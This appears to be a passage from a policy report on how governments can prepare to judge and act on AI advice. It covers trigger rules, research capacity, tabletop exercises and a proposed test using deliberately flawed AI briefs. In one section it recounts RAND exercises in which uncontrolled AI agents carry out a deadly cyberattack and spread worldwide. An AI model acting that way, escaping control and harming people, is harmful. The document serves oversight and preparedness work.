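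Ministers can decide in advance what they will do if certain evidence appears. *Infinite Potential*, a 2026 report on economic disruption by the American research organisation RAND, recommends this for unemployment caused by AI. It proposes that governments authorise emergency fiscal tools beforehand, to take effect when job losses cross a threshold.

A calculation shows why it helps to agree on a trigger early. Suppose the chance that the farm strain will cause a pandemic is 0.3%, which is below the 0.8% at which a full cull was worth its cost in the earlier example. Suppose also that the virus turns up in farm mammals in 80% of outbreaks that are heading for a pandemic and in 5% of the others. If it turns up, the chance of a pandemic becomes

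(0.8 × 0.003) / (0.8 × 0.003 + 0.05 × 0.997) ≈ 4.6%

The cull is now well worth its cost. But in more than 95% of the cases in which this evidence appears, no pandemic would have followed even without a cull. A cabinet that decides afresh each time will remember the last cull, which probably looked pointless. If the cabinet agrees on the trigger before an outbreak, it will already have accepted that most of these culls will look like mistakes.

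Triggers fail when they measure the wrong thing. In 2009 several European governments had influenza vaccine contracts that took effect once the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Its criteria covered how widely a virus had spread, not how severe the disease was. It declared a pandemic on 11 June, the disease was milder than many had feared, and governments were left with millions of surplus doses. A trigger should therefore start a procedure, such as a cabinet meeting within a day with a draft order ready, rather than the cull itself. This also leaves the minister the discretion that courts expect her to exercise.

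Emergency procedures need drafting, legal checks and rehearsal, mostly by lawyers before a crisis. Vaintrob warns that agencies drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the capacity to comply, particularly in a crisis, and recommends a few that are easy to follow. An end date is easy to follow, but governments can easily extend it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. American law requires a president to renew such a declaration every year to keep it in force, and presidents renewed this one for more than four decades. An end date restrains a government more if renewal requires a vote and a published account of what the power has achieved.

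### What research teaches the people who do it

Firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. Cohen and Levinthal attribute this to the similarity between solving problems and learning. A chemist who has tried three ways to make a compound, two of which failed, has the concepts she needs to understand why a rival's fourth way works.

The same may be true of research on advanced AI. Someone who spends three years studying how governments could verify an AI treaty may produce findings that an AI adviser surpasses in an afternoon. But she will also have learned which assumptions such schemes depend on and where earlier proposals failed, so she may be better placed than most to notice when the adviser's scheme has the same fault. This is an inference from the theory. Nobody has shown that people who have researched the consequences of advanced AI are better than others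 at judging AI advice on the subject.

Medicine offers some related evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. Long practice protected readers considerably, but even the very experienced ones rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

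The gap was smaller in teaching. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors who saw only an AI's label were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI had got wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. Radiologists and tutors also get more feedback than someone who studies unsigned treaties, so her experience may protect her less against an AI's mistakes.

The strongest objection is cost. Employing one researcher for three years costs as much as a week's course for about 120 officials, and the trial in Pakistan shows that a course can work. Cohen and Levinthal themselves list advanced technical training as a direct way to build absorptive capacity. They also say that a firm's own research matters less when outside knowledge is closely targeted to the firm's needs, and an AI adviser can tailor its explanations very closely to the needs of the institution it advises.

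This objection holds for most officials, who need to follow an argument and know when to call for help. A course is the cheaper way to teach that. The objection is less convincing for the few people they will call. On new questions, somebody has to do research before there is anything to teach. Training also tends to use problems with known answers, while the reviewer of a strategic brief has no known answer to check against. A small group with research experience therefore looks worth paying for alongside a much larger group with training.

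That small group can help the cabinet only if its members are available when the advice arrives and somebody asks them. Governments could make this more likely by putting officials on research teams, or by funding researchers who agree to serve in an emergency. Waiting also risks lockout, in which a government with nobody working in the field may not be able to tell which training it lacks.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

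RAND has run exercises on invented AI crises with several hundred people since 2025. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs in about a year, each using one of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. That is about 13 players per run for two hours each.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these runs in detail. Players took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers, with no preparation. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it and were spreading worldwide. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The rest of the players were analysts from RAND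 and elsewhere.

Players' recommendations depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if the AI agents had acted alone, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Seeing that they could not do both, they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but did not know whether the government could, and wished somebody had written a plan beforehand.

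Other scenarios produced similar requests. For *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" describes seven games about a Chinese campaign to exploit American anger at AI, in which players struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and what to do.

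SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* reports that members and staff of two US House committees took part in an exercise simulating a crisis over Taiwan, with AI-driven attacks on American ports, railways and airports. Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with people from government, universities and business, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* reports that the US Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise in April 2026, and that the head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to improve.

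These exercises are good at revealing missing plans and powers, which players notice when they try to use them, but they are weak evidence that anyone got better at making decisions. Smith and colleagues recorded what players discussed and wanted, but did not score their decisions or compare them with those of an untrained group. The scenario also strongly influences the findings, since people who face an attack of unknown origin will naturally ask who did it. Longer experience with games doesn't make up for the lack of measurement. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 runs of the game Intelligence Rising over four years, but their lessons come from the facilitators' own observations.

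Two hours is also very little practice by Cohen and Levinthal's standard. Smith and colleagues' players faced a crisis that AI had caused, but a human expert briefed them. Testing whether officials can use an AI adviser requires giving them AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong.

### A test with forty briefs

Suppose the agriculture ministry tests a team of six officials by giving them 40 briefs from an AI adviser, each recommending a decision. Thirty are sound, and the organisers have planted an error in each of the other ten. The errors could include an invented source, a wrong sum, a real study that doesn't support the claim, a false assumption about local farms and a missing option. The team knows some briefs may be flawed but not how many. It accepts or rejects each recommendation, and for those it accepts, it has two days to draft the order, find the money and name the legal power.

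The organisers record how many sound and flawed briefs the team accepts, how long each decision takes, and how many of the accepted sound briefs it acts on in time. Here are invented results for three ministries:

| | Ministry A | Ministry B | Ministry C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound briefs accepted | 28 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Flawed briefs accepted | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Median time to a decision | 20 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
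| Accepted sound briefs acted on in time | 25 of 28 | 15 of 17 | 6 of 27 |
| Correct decisions to accept or reject | 30 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Ministry A has trouble judging advice. It accepts nearly everything within 20 minutes, and gets exactly as many decisions right as it would by accepting every brief unread. It needs practice in finding errors. Ministry B relies on the advice too little, rejecting 13 sound briefs to catch seven flawed ones. A course on the dangers of AI would probably make this worse. Ministry C judges well but seldom acts, so it needs lawyers, money and standing procedures more than training.

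The last row of the table depends on the organisers' choice to make a quarter of the briefs wrong. Ministry C rejects 80% of flawed briefs and 10% of sound ones, so it is eight times as likely to reject a flawed brief as a sound one. By the override rule, its rejections improve on accepting everything only if the adviser is right less than eight-ninths of the time, or about 89%. With a better adviser, even Ministry C should accept every brief, if all errors do equal harm. The two rejection rates are therefore more informative about a ministry than its total score.

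Ten flawed briefs give only a rough idea of those rates. Ministry C accepted two of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Even a team that accepts a quarter of flawed briefs in the long run has a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of accepting none of the ten. The test can separate Ministry A from Ministry C, since a gap as large as eight against two would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but it cannot separate Ministry B from Ministry C on flawed briefs.

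It would also be a poor way to tell whether a course had worked. The organisers would need about 36 flawed briefs before the course and 36 different ones after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in Ministry A's acceptance of flawed briefs from 80% to 50%. Several teams could share the work, but if they all see the same ten errors, they will all miss one that is very subtle. It is better to write a sound and a flawed version of each brief and give different versions to different teams.

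Another team should answer the same questions without AI advice, so that the organisers can tell mistakes caused by the advice from mistakes caused by hard questions. In *AI Knows Best?*, people who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the questions the AI got wrong than people who saw one, so the extra mistakes could be attributed to the AI. Independent experts should also check the briefs that are supposed to be sound, since a team that rejects one may have found a mistake the organisers missed. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so real mistakes by earlier models are better test material when the organisers can find them.

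At an hour per brief, the test takes six officials about a week each, and preparing the briefs will take longer. The organisers also have to keep the flawed briefs out of the ministry's working files. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that on 9 November 1979 American air-defence aircraft took off because a recorded missile-attack scenario had gone out by mistake. Checks exposed the error in under six minutes. A flawed brief about poultry could stay in a ministry's files for years, and an AI that searches those files might cite it.

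### How preparation goes wrong

A government can set up a red team and hold an annual exercise, then ignore the findings of both. Brian Donohue, a security researcher, told Hurley in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that organisations without a clear aim for an exercise end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons", with nothing measurable to show for it. A government can check for this by counting how many decisions the unit's questions have changed. If the unit has raised 20 questions in a year and changed no decision, either the ministers were right every time or nobody was listening. The US Army could likewise count how many of its 19 points somebody had dealt with a year later.

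Staff may also lose skills by using the systems they are supposed to check. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of procedures. Afterwards, the rate was 22% in procedures done without AI. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. A ministry could guard against the same loss by having officials write, say, every fifth brief without AI. This takes time, and busy managers will be tempted to cancel it.

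Training on one company's model can tie a ministry to that company, because officials get used to how the model responds and build their routines around it. The ministry could switch the model off for a day without warning and see whether officials can continue their work on a rival company's model. It could also include briefs from two suppliers in the test. RAND's report on economic disruption recommends that governments learn to evaluate leading AI systems independently instead of relying on what the companies report. Being able to do so would make it easier to leave a supplier whose model had fallen behind.

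A ministry can also become more willing to accept advice without getting better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of trials. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest version to 66.9% with the richest, which broke the advice down and explained it. This happened because people followed more of the advice, most of which was right, and not because they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

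Over the whole experiment, people rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They were therefore about 1.4 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, but the override rule required them to be three times as likely. They would have scored 75% by always agreeing. A ministry that counted only correct decisions would record the richer version as a success. If it then moved to harder questions, on which the adviser was right only 40% of the time, the same readiness to agree would lower its score.
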